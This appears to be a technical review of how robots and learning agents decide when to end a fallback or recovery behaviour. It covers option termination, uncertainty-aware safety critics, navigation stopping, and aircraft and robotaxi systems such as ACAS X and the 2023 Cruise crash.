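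The first such estimates come from a critic that has learned almost nothing, so the choice is close to arbitrary. The agent then hardly ever tries the other actions in that state, so a wrong choice persists. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. They count a state as necrotic for an option if the option has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

In one version of the task, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But different options were necrotic in different states, so the share of states with no usable option fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. Even so, in 43% of all states, the agent with eight options picked a necrotic one although a usable one was available.

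If this explanation is right, fixing the fault should remove the need for extra options. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied them, and continued training each copy in two ways: as before, or with 10% of moves chosen at random. They then tested the finished policies without those random moves, using the original reward of 1 at the goal. The table gives the expected number of steps:

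| Options | Training as before | With random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

In Four Rooms, all 350 seeds improved with a single option, and they performed about as well as with eight options and no random moves. Ending a single option makes no difference because the agent can only pick it again. Good performance in Four Rooms is therefore no evidence that an agent has learned useful endings.

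Unlike Four Rooms, which one policy can solve, many systems have good reason to keep the nominal policy and the fallback separate. For example, engineers may have verified only the fallback, or the fallback may be a person. Better exploration cannot merge the two, so the system still needs a rule for switching between them.

### When blocking exploration helps

The regret result concerns the worst case, and Liu and Jing give an example in which the learned rule does better. The good option always gives a reward of 1 and the bad one always gives 0. The agent first tries the bad option's two actions, then the good option's two. From then on, the learned rule keeps the good option running, so the total loss stays at 2. The agent that always ends its options returns to the bad one at step 11, and again at longer and longer intervals.

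Logarithmic regret allows an unlimited number of trials of a bad option, as long as they become rare. If that option is returning to a hazard that is still present, every new trial could cause an accident. But an agent that never tries to return cannot discover that returning has become safe. Training in a simulator reduces this conflict because accidents there do no harm, though the simulated hazard must resemble the real one.

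### When switching has a real cost

The proof also assumes that switching options carries no penalty. Liu and Jing call deliberation costs a stopgap, because these lower β without removing what raises it, and they leave open whether such a cost provably helps. If ending an option actually carries a penalty of η, however, the second step of their argument fails, because an agent that ends its best option and picks it again loses η and gains nothing. It should continue the option instead.

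In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Atari games, with a penalty for computing time each time they chose an option. Each option repeats one action for a set number of steps. They note that without the penalty, the estimated values don't distinguish between options that need very different amounts of computing. With the same computing budget for training, the penalised agents did better than those trained without the penalty in 75% of the games and used a third as much computing on average.

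*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a hard limit on the number of decisions instead of a penalty. The model observes its situation, plans eight actions, and chooses whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight before observing again. An episode fails if the model reaches the limit before finishing the task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it can be useful to spend a decision on checking after a risky push.

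Li and colleagues compared these learned lengths with the best fixed length in seven settings, including puzzles, simulated household tasks and simulated science experiments. The learned lengths raised success rates by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points and reduced the average number of decisions. On the sliding puzzle, success rose from 45.3% to 60.9%.

The comparison favours the learned lengths in one respect, because the fixed lengths were tested on a model trained to vary its length. An earlier version of the model, trained only on examples, solved 48.4% of the sliding puzzles with its best fixed length, which reduces the gain to 12.5 points. The smallest gain, 3.1 points on Sokoban, is also weak evidence because it may be only two puzzles. All the published puzzle results are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 test puzzles.

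In both studies the agent decides in advance how long to continue, so it cannot respond if a danger passes or gets worse in the meantime. The results show that learning how long to commit can help when frequent decisions are undesirable, but neither study tests an exit condition that checks the state at every step.

### How long an option should last

Klissarov and colleagues describe commitment as a possible limitation of options, because an agent cannot change course before an option ends, even in states where the option is no longer a good choice. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, weighs this limitation against the burden of making each decision. It defines a commitment loss that depends on how long an option lasts. Longer options require fewer decisions, but errors in the agent's model of its environment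 accumulate while an option runs.

The analysis covers two sources of error. In one, the agent has learned its model from limited data. In the other, something outside the agent's control changes while the option runs, and the agent observes it only when the option ends. For each, the paper derives the best termination probabilities from the cost of a decision and the size of the error.

A simplified, constructed example shows the trade-off. Suppose each decision costs η, and model error adds a loss of c × d per step for an option that lasts d steps. The average loss per step is

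η/d + c × d

which is smallest at d = √(η/c). If η = 1 and c = 0.01, the best length is 10 steps. If the error is four times as large, it is 5 steps. If decisions are free, the shortest possible option is best, which agrees with Liu and Jing's result.

The second source of error applies only to a robot that shelters where its sensors can't detect the hazard. The robot has to interrupt its fallback from time to time to check whether the hazard is still there.

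### A test with a fallback

None of these experiments includes a fallback. Liu and Jing also kept the goal in one place, whereas Bacon and colleagues had tested how fast an agent recovers after the goal moves. Ammoura and colleagues found that their value-based charge helped most just after such a change, but they did not include an agent that ends its option at every step.

A direct test would keep the nominal policy, the fallback and the entry condition fixed, and vary only the rule for leaving the fallback. It would compare a learned termination condition β with an agent that chooses between the two policies at every step using the same value estimates. After learning has stopped, it should count exits that come too early separately from those that come too late. It should also record how often, during training, the agent would have returned to the nominal policy but β kept the fallback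 running, to show whether the learned rule blocks exploration.

If Liu and Jing are right, a learned β brings no benefit when switching has no cost, unless blocking exploration happens to help. When switching has a real cost, an agent that chooses at every step can also account for it, by switching only when the other policy is better by more than η. If this agent does as well as the one with the learned β, the benefit comes from accounting for the cost, and the designer does not need to train a separate termination function.

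## Do learned exit conditions hold in unfamiliar emergencies?

Emergencies are rare and varied, so an agent will often have to end a fallback in a situation that its training did not include. In published tests, learned exit conditions become less accurate when scenes look different from those in training, and most of the added errors are dangers the agent fails to detect. After some mechanical faults, an agent can relearn what is dangerous from a small amount of new data. None of this work tests an exit condition in a new kind of emergency before the agent has had a chance to learn from it.

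### Three kinds of change

A situation can differ from training in several ways, with different effects on the exit:

- A change of appearance alters what the sensors pick up, for instance through new lighting, furniture or objects. The right moment to leave the fallback stays the same, but the agent may not recognise it.
- A change of dynamics alters the effect of the agent's actions. The right moment itself moves, and the sensors may show nothing unusual.
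- A new kind of emergency alters what it means for the danger to be over.

Suppose a robot moves at 0.8 m/s, can brake at 1.6 m/s², and has learned to return control when it has 0.3 m of free space ahead. It needs 0.2 m to stop, so this exit is safe. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 0.4 m, so the same exit is unsafe, although the camera images may look the same.

A learned exit test can fail completely in a new kind of emergency. If a safety critic has learned only from collisions, its risk estimate stays low while the robot's battery overheats. A temperature alarm might start the fallback, but the exit test would pass immediately and the robot would go back to work.

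It also matters whether the agent can learn after the change. Ammoura and colleagues kept training their agents after the goal moved, so their results measure how fast an agent adapts. But a drone that loses a motor has to rely on what it has already learned.

### Stopping in unseen buildings

Researchers have tested the learned decision to stop many times in unfamiliar places, using vision-and-language navigation. In this task, a robot follows a written route through a building and has to choose a "stop" action when it arrives. This isn't an emergency, but the robot has to recognise from camera images that its task is over. A run succeeds only if the robot stops within 3 m of the goal. Researchers also count the runs that come within 3 m at any point, so the difference between the two counts is the number of runs that reached the goal but didn't end there.

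Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, tested a small navigation model on 1,839 routes in 11 buildings that were not in its training data. They also list published results for other systems on the same routes. The table shows AlphaNav and four other systems that navigate by ordinary colour camera:

| System | Runs that pass the goal (%) | Runs that stop there (%) | Share of passing runs that succeed (%) |
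|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 49.1 | 37.4 | 76 |
| StreamVLN | 62.5 | 52.8 | 84 |
| AlphaNav | 62.2 | 53.3 | 86 |
| JOP-VLN | 76.4 | 69.9 | 91 |
| Efficient-VLN, version 2 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 94 |

The systems that find the goal more often also stop more reliably once they reach it. That reliability is measured only on runs that reach the goal, so it leaves out runs in which the robot stops too early, for example in the wrong room. AlphaNav's robot stopped without ever coming within 3 m of the goal in 34.0% of runs, and passed the goal but still failed in 8.9%.

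Karim and colleagues then gave one trained model a perfect stop signal and left its navigation unchanged. Its success rate rose from 53.6% to 72.5%. Only 62.2% of its ordinary runs had come near the goal, so at least 10 points of the final success rate came from runs that the learned stop would have ended too soon.

A different threshold would not have fixed this. When Karim and colleagues varied it from 0.6 to 0.9, the success rate stayed between 51.6% and 53.3%. The stop estimate distinguishes states fairly well, scoring a state where the robot should stop higher than one where it shouldn't about 89% of the time. However, an average run contains about 26 decisions, and one wrong stop ends the run.

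AlphaNav's success rate was 60.8% in the buildings used for training, about seven points higher than in new ones. Karim and colleagues had also used runs in the training buildings to choose the model's settings, which tends to raise that figure. The gap includes navigation errors, so it does not measure how much worse the model became at stopping. With longer instructions from another data set, again in unseen buildings, 55.2% of runs passed the goal and 40.8% stopped there. This means that 74% of the runs that passed the goal stopped at it, compared with 86% on the original routes.

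Other systems tend to make the opposite error, failing to stop when they reach the goal. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 routes without training it for the task. The surrounding software accepted a stop in 21 runs, and 18 of those stops were in the right place. In eight other runs, the robot was at the goal when it ran out of actions. In one of these, it was 0.68 m from the goal and the model's last command was to move forward. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) reports that robots reached the goal and then walked away from it in 9.6% of 1,800 trials, accounting for nearly a quarter of all failures. In *C²Nav* (2026), 41 of 100 runs reached the goal area, but only 31 ended successfully.

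*Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) examined 18 failures and found five in which the robot followed an essentially correct route but stopped at the wrong landmark. In all five, the robot had at least 380 actions left, so lack of time does not explain the early stops.

Explicitly recognizing the goal seems to help. The system in *StopWatch* (2026) searches for a named object and predicts whether the object is visible and roughly how far away it is. It outperformed earlier systems on all six benchmarks, mainly because it was better at stopping.

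Stopping in the wrong room corresponds to a false all-clear in a fallback, and walking past the goal corresponds to a late exit. These tests are easier than an emergency in two ways. The goal is a place or object that the robot can see, and the floor and the robot's motors behave as they did in training.

### A critic that estimates its own uncertainty

A safety critic estimates the risk of every state, including states unlike any in its training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds an estimate of how well the data support each risk estimate. Its design otherwise resembles Recovery RL.

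At each step, the critic receives the camera images, the robot's own readings and the action that the nominal policy proposes. It outputs four numbers, m, ν, a and b, which give

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

uncertainty = b / (ν (a − 1))

The number m sets the risk estimate, ν represents the amount of evidence behind it, and a and b describe how much the training targets vary. The recovery policy acts if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, and control returns to the nominal policy at the first step where both are below.

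In the robot experiment, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose the critic outputs m = −1.5, a = 3 and b = 1 for a proposed action. The risk is then about 0.18, which is below the limit. If ν = 10, the uncertainty is 0.05 and control returns to the nominal policy. If ν = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy stays in control, even though the risk estimate is the same.

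The critic learns m from the same kind of target as Recovery RL's critic, converted to a scale without upper or lower limits. To discourage false confidence, training adds a penalty proportional to

|z − m| × (2ν + a)

where z is the converted target. If the estimate is wrong by 2 and a = 3, this expression equals 46 for ν = 10 but only 10 for ν = 1. The critic therefore does better to output a small ν where its predictions are often wrong.

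Shithil and Liu checked whether the uncertainty reflects a lack of data by training the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs from one dangerous region. The uncertainty fell as the data grew. This doesn't guarantee high uncertainty in every unfamiliar state, because the same network produces both ν and the risk estimate and has to extrapolate both far from the training data.

The recovery policy learned in advance from 150 human demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the physical robot. In each one, a person steered the robot out of a near-failure. Learning from demonstrations avoids having the robot explore close to danger.

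### What happened under shift

Shithil and Liu used three tasks. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, and carry a nut to a peg and fit it on. In the third, a physical arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board.

The table shows how well the critic separated safe runs from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs the critic detected and the share of safe runs it accepted, so random guessing gives 0.5.

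| Measure | Conditions | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Familiar | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| | Shifted | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Unsafe runs detected | Familiar | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| | Shifted | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Safe runs accepted | Familiar | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| | Shifted | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Under shift, balanced accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points. The critic accepted safe runs about as often as before, but the share of unsafe runs it detected fell by 18 to 25 points. It missed 27% of unsafe runs with the blocks, 52% with the nut and 43% with the USB connector. For an exit condition, missing an unsafe run is more dangerous than rejecting a safe one, because it could end the emergency response too early.

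SEVI still did better than the other methods. The strongest of these, a group of separately trained critics, had balanced accuracies of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.64 under shift. The uncertainty estimate improved detection in unfamiliar conditions but did not prevent the decline.

The next table gives the average number of unsafe events during training. All three versions with recovery use the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the critic and the switching test.

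| Method | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Recovery with an ordinary risk critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI, risk test only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty tests | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Adding the uncertainty test reduced unsafe events by about a third with the blocks, a seventh with the nut and half with the USB connector. It did not make the robot too cautious to learn, and the final success rate on the USB task was higher with both tests (83%) than with the risk test alone (66%). Because the same test decides both entry and exit, these figures don't separate the unsafe events it prevented by starting the recovery earlier from those it prevented by ending it later.

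The shifts were also mild compared with a new emergency. In simulation, Shithil and Liu changed the task's visual appearance and arrangement. On the physical robot, they added distracting objects and changed the cable layout. The dangers were still those the critic had learned to predict, such as a dropped nut or too much force. The shifted tests measured only the critic's predictions, so they don't show how often the robot would have resumed its task too soon.

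Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee that violations will be avoided and that, early in training, control can switch repeatedly near the edge of failure. The test uses the same thresholds in both directions, so it has no hysteresis.

### Why repeated checks help less than they seem to

An agent in a fallback checks its exit condition at every step, so a small error rate adds up. Suppose an emergency lasts 50 steps and each check has a 2% chance of a false all-clear. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Requiring three clear readings in a row reduces that chance to about 0.04%.

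In unfamiliar situations, the cause of an error usually persists from one check to the next. If the critic has never encountered smoke, it will probably misjudge the next smoky image too. Suppose that 2% of emergencies are of a type that the critic can't recognise, and that it gives a clear reading in 90% of checks during these. In all other emergencies, it does so in 0.2% of checks. The average error rate is still about 2% per check, but the results are different:

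| Exit rule | False all-clears, independent errors (%) | False all-clears, concentrated errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One clear reading | 64 | 11 |
| Three clear readings in a row | 0.04 | 2 |

Requiring three readings removes nearly all false all-clears in the familiar emergencies but almost none in the unfamiliar ones, which make up the remaining 2%.

Such errors can persist, as they did for a monitor in *RoboRecover* that classifies each camera frame as normal or disturbed. On held-out frames from its training scenarios, the monitor misclassified about 14% of disturbed frames as normal. It then checked every step of 200 test runs that all began in a disturbed state. If its errors were independent at that rate, it would miss three disturbed frames in a row about 0.3% of the time, but it never detected a disturbance in 48 of the runs (24%).

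SEVI's missed runs support the same conclusion. Its critic evaluates actions throughout a run but still failed to flag about half of the unsafe nut runs under distribution shift. Adding a second sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a gas sensor alongside a camera, is more useful than taking another reading from the same one.

### When uncertainty keeps the wrong fallback running

An uncertainty test relies on the fallback being the better choice when the agent doesn't know what is happening. This is reasonable for a delivery robot whose fallback is to park in an empty yard, but dangerous for one whose fallback is to stand still in a flooding building. Because the water looks unfamiliar, the robot's uncertainty stays high and it doesn't move.

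SEVI's test evaluates only the nominal policy's action. Suppose that in a flood, driving on has a true risk of 0.2 and standing still has a true risk of 0.7. If the critic has little data on floods, the test rejects driving on because the critic's estimate is uncertain, and the robot stands still without checking whether that is safer. SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, compares the two risks and would favour driving on if both estimates were right. But the critic has no more data on standing still in a flood than on driving through one, so either estimate could be wrong.

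Uncertainty also measures unfamiliarity, which can remain after the danger has passed. After a fire, for example, a corridor may be safe but black with soot. Images of it still differ from the training data, so the test can keep the robot in its fallback until someone paints the walls or retrains the critic.

SEVI rewards its recovery policy for reducing predicted risk but not uncertainty, so the policy can settle in a state with low predicted risk and high uncertainty, from which control never returns. The human demonstrations make this less likely in familiar tasks because they end in ordinary working positions. But in an unfamiliar emergency, the recovery policy is as far from its training data as the critic is.

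Changes in dynamics can cause the opposite failure. If a wet floor looks dry, the critic receives familiar inputs and may output a low risk with low uncertainty. Both tests then pass, and the robot resumes too fast to stop in time. SEVI's USB robot also measures force and torque, so it could detect some physical changes that a camera misses, but only after they affect those readings.

When a person is available, the agent can end the wait by calling for help after a set time in the fallback. Returning control to the nominal policy when that time runs out would defeat the purpose of the uncertainty test.

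### Can the nominal policy resume?

The nominal policy may be unable to continue from where the fallback leaves the robot, even when the danger has passed. *RoboRecover* measures how well a policy can continue from a disturbed state, such as a dropped object or a wrong grip, but it doesn't test any exit condition. It replays a recorded series of actions that ends in the disturbed state. A policy then takes over with the original instruction and its full allowance of steps.

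The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Policy | From standard starts (%) | From disturbed states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 85.2 | 37.8 |
| π₀.₅ | 94.2 | 64.4 |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7 | 46.8 |
| UnifoLM | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8 | 52.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8 | 54.0 |

All six policies succeeded at least 85% of the time from standard starts, but the best reached only 64.4% from disturbed states. UnifoLM had the highest success rate from standard starts but ranked fourth from disturbed states. Designers therefore can't use a policy's success rate from standard starts to judge whether it is ready to resume.

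The size of the drop depends on how the benchmark chose its states. It kept only states from which four reference policies together succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials, and those four are among the six policies in the table. This removed states where the reference policies nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so the 64.4% does not estimate how often an ordinary handback succeeds.

Returning control to the policy that caused the trouble can be especially likely to fail. On another set of simulated tasks, RoboTwin, policies succeeded in only 15% to 20% of trials that began from disturbed states produced by their own failures. The best alternative policy succeeded in 58% to 70% of trials from the same states. Some of this gap comes from selection, since the states were taken from runs that the original policy had failed. But the same selection occurs when a fallback starts because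 the nominal policy is failing.

In one experiment, a correction policy trained on other policies' successful recoveries controlled the arm for 30 steps and then returned control to π₀.₅. Success from disturbed states rose from 64.4% to 71.2%, and to 75.5% when the monitor decided when to start the correction. In both cases, a timer ended the correction whether or not it had worked.

Rewinding the simulation by 30 steps and letting π₀.₅ continue worked slightly better, with 74.0% success, or 77.0% when the monitor chose when to rewind. This suggests that a good fallback should return the robot to a state that the nominal policy can handle. A physical robot can sometimes retrace its movements, but it can't undo damage such as a broken cup.

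### Failures outside the catalogue

Another approach is to list the failures in advance and train a separate recovery policy for each. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, did this for a robot that sorts vegetables, throws away cans and packs a toolbox. They ran the nominal policy in simulation, used a vision-language model to group its failures into categories, and trained a correction policy for each.

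In use, that model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognises a failure from the catalogue with enough confidence, the matching correction policy adjusts the nominal policy's movements. Otherwise, the nominal policy continues alone.

The correction also ends when the model no longer detects a known failure, either because the correction has succeeded or because the situation has changed into one outside the catalogue. If a dropped can rolls under a table and the model has no category for that, the correction stops and the nominal policy resumes with the can still missing. An unknown failure therefore returns control to the nominal policy just as a successful recovery does, which is the opposite of SEVI's rule.

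Corrections raised the average success rate on the physical robot from 26.7% to 61.7%. Hu and colleagues then replaced some of the objects, for example using tomatoes instead of pumpkins and a roll of tape instead of a cable. Success fell to 10.0% without corrections and 53.3% with them. The moderate change in appearance and shape therefore reduced success less with the recovery system than with the nominal policy alone. The types of failure, such as dropping an object or leaving a lid open, stayed the same.

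The model identified the category correctly in 84.6% of 117 failures on the physical robot. This figure measures how well it distinguishes known failures within the same task, so it doesn't show how the model handles an unknown one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must be able to reproduce each recoverable failure in simulation before the robot can use a correction for it. Engineers can add a new failure to the catalogue later, but the robot can't learn the correction during the trial in which the failure first occurs.

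### Learning from the changed system

An agent that survives an unfamiliar emergency can use the experience to update its exit condition. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) studied an early version of this for safety critics, aiming for a critic that could adapt quickly after a fault, such as a leg joint losing power.

Their method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to be easy to retrain. Let ψ be the critic's starting parameters and Lᵢ its prediction error on data from fault i. One training step on that fault gives

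ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇Lᵢ(ψ)

where α is the step size and ∇Lᵢ(ψ) is the gradient, the direction in which the error increases fastest. Ordinary training on all the faults together would look for a ψ that makes the errors Lᵢ(ψ) small. MESA looks for a ψ that makes the errors Lᵢ(ψᵢ) small, so the critic becomes accurate after a short adjustment to each fault.

After a new fault, MESA trains its critic further on a small data set from the changed robot and trains the recovery policy on the same data. The agent then learns its task under Recovery RL's switching rule while continuing to update both. In simulation, MESA reduced violations by up to a factor of two compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. The advantage was clearest for two simulated legged robots with disabled joints. In two simple navigation tasks, a critic trained on all the data together did nearly as well, perhaps because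 the changes there hardly affected which behaviour was safe.

Luo and colleagues also tested a fault that was not in the training data. The half-cheetah robot's faulty joints kept between 50% and 95% of their power, whereas in training they had lost all of it. MESA again had fewer violations than the critic trained on all the data together. This is evidence that MESA can adapt to new dynamics, although a weakened joint is a milder form of the fault used in training.

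The new data have to include accidents. For the half-cheetah, the data set from the changed robot contained 40,000 steps and 2,400 violations. A quarter as much data worked almost as well, but an eighth did not. A robot in a real emergency can't hit the ground hundreds of times to learn when it is safe to resume, so the approach suits faults that engineers can reproduce on a test bench or in a simulator, or that have already affected other robots of the same model.

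The early data also consist largely of violations, so the adapted critic starts with pessimistic estimates and becomes less cautious as the agent gains experience. At first, the agent should therefore return to the nominal policy later than necessary rather than before it is safe, as long as the fallback remains safe after the fault.

*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) adapts the nominal policy instead of the critic. After a failed attempt, the robot arm returns to a fixed starting position while the objects stay where they are. The program identifies the actions that probably caused the failure, makes them less likely in ten quick training steps, and runs the policy again. Small random changes to the arm's movements help the policy find alternatives.

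On six simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 47.0% of runs with one attempt. Allowing up to five attempts without any learning raised this to 59.1%, and adding the learning and random changes raised it to 63.4%. About three quarters of the improvement came from retrying. The arm could retry because the task can usually still be completed after a missed grasp.

Hao and colleagues note that their method has no failure detector. It relies on the environment to signal whether an attempt succeeded, and on a time limit to end an attempt that is making no progress. A robot that resumes after an unfamiliar emergency may get no such signal until it has another accident.

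## Do designed exit rules do better in the field?

Hand-designed exit rules have a good record on fighter jets, where engineers can model the danger well. On city streets, they have ended stops both too early and too late. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped with a pedestrian underneath it and drove on a twentieth of a second later. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis waited at dark traffic lights for confirmations that came late. None of these systems learned its exit condition from reward, so their records don't provide a direct comparison between designed and learned rules. The nearest comparison comes from airliners, for which engineers developed an optimised successor to a hand-written system.

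| System | Exceptional behaviour | What ends it | Origin of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS (fighter jets) | Automatic roll and pull-up | The aircraft is no longer about to hit the ground, or the pilot overrides | Hand-designed |
| TCAS (airliners) | Advice to climb or descend | The encounter passes a written test | Hand-designed |
| ACAS X (successor to TCAS) | Advice to climb or descend | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest expected cost | Optimised on a model |
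| Cruise robotaxi | Stop after a collision | The software's diagnosis calls for pulling over | Hand-designed |
| Waymo robotaxi | Wait at a dark traffic light | A remote worker confirms that the car may go | Hand-designed, with a person deciding |

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in May 2016, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital map to scan the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions. It starts a recovery at the last instant that still avoids a collision.

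The system starts late by design. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when a ground collision would otherwise happen. This keeps unnecessary recoveries rare.

Hobbs and colleagues place Auto GCAS among systems that replace a command only when safety requires it and otherwise let it through unchanged. The pilot's commands therefore take effect again once the aircraft no longer needs the recovery. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system.

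If the pilot is still unconscious when the system hands back control and the jet starts another dive, the entry test should trigger another recovery. This makes an early exit much less dangerous, as it does in the Simplex designs.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the counts were made at different times. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before the system entered service. That is about one every five minutes, far more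 practice than ordinary flying would provide.

The saves are good evidence that the entry test and the manoeuvre work. They are weaker evidence about the exit, because they don't show how soon each pilot regained control or whether regaining it at a different time would have been better.

The problem also suits a designed rule because the terrain is fixed and mapped before the flight, and engineers know how fast an F-16 can roll and climb. A learned exit rule might also do well under these conditions.

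### ACAS X and the price of an alert

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, but it doesn't fly the aircraft. When the danger has passed, the pilots hear "clear of conflict", as Aerospace America explains.

TCAS follows written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. Further rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse the advice. Kochenderfer (2010) describes a system that engineers had tuned over many years, with "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost".

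A gap in these rules contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions and descended too. Reversing the second crew's advice would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it, and engineers later changed them.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the successor, ACAS X. Its designers specified a Markov decision process, the kind of model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards used in reinforcement learning. The model has up to 10 million states, covering the positions and speeds of both aircraft. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the action with the highest expected reward in every state. This takes about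 ten minutes and produces a table that the aircraft carries.

In flight, the system repeats three steps every second:

1. It updates its estimate of where both aircraft are and how they are moving, as a set of probabilities.
2. It looks up the expected cost of each possible piece of advice, and of giving none.
3. It chooses the one with the lowest expected cost.

"Clear of conflict" is the choice of giving no advice, so the system decides whether to end an alert in the same way as it decides whether to start one. Slides by the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, give these rewards:

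| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversing the advice | −0.01 |
| Strengthening the advice | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict | +0.0001 |

Without the small reward for "clear of conflict", continuing an alert after the danger had passed could carry no penalty, and the optimisation would not favour ending it.

These rewards and penalties can make the system continue an alert that it would not start. Suppose, as a constructed example, that starting an alert incurs a single penalty of 0.01, and each second without an alert earns a "clear of conflict" reward of 0.0001. Giving advice for the next 20 seconds would lower the probability of a near collision by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.005. If no alert is active, starting one would incur the 0.01 penalty and lose 20 × 0.0001 in rewards, a total of 0.012, so the system stays silent. If an alert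 is already active, continuing it loses only the 0.002 in rewards, so the system continues.

Penalizing the start of an alert produces hysteresis without an explicitly set second threshold. This penalty applies only when an alert starts, whereas the deliberation cost in option-critic applies whenever an option ends.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the two systems on simulated encounters and on recorded radar tracks. Near collisions were about 46% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. The number of alerts depended on the type of encounter:

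| Encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height | 2,023 | 444 | −78 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37 |

ACAS X did worse than the hand-written rules on parallel approaches because its designers had left these approaches out of the model. Two aircraft landing side by side are close together but rarely in danger, so a model without this procedure overestimates the risk. The failure produced unnecessary alerts rather than collisions, but it shows that an optimised rule, like a hand-written one, can fail in situations its designers left out.

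People also still set the penalties. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes tuning them so that alerts would suit pilots and controllers as well as reduce collisions. Kochenderfer and colleagues report six rounds of testing and adjustment with a team of experts.

Among these systems, ACAS X is the closest to a learned exit condition, but it doesn't learn from its own flights. A computer optimises its table in advance, and the table stays fixed until engineers replace it. The comparison with TCAS comes from simulation rather than from flights in service.

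### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
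|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
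| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its designers had set it to pull over after some collisions so that it would not block traffic or be hit again. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, and it moved partly because of a mapping error.

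The car performed two exceptional behaviours, an emergency stop and then a pullover. The software wrongly cleared it to leave the stop. According to Exponent's findings, as reported by Carrier Management (2024), the car could have stayed where it was. It moved because the software had misdiagnosed the type of collision, and the rule for what to do next relied on that diagnosis.

The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system worked as built in a situation its design did not handle.

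A second designed rule limited the harm. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the car's response to wheel slip ended it after 20. This response required only evidence that the car was not moving as commanded, so it did not depend on detecting the pedestrian.

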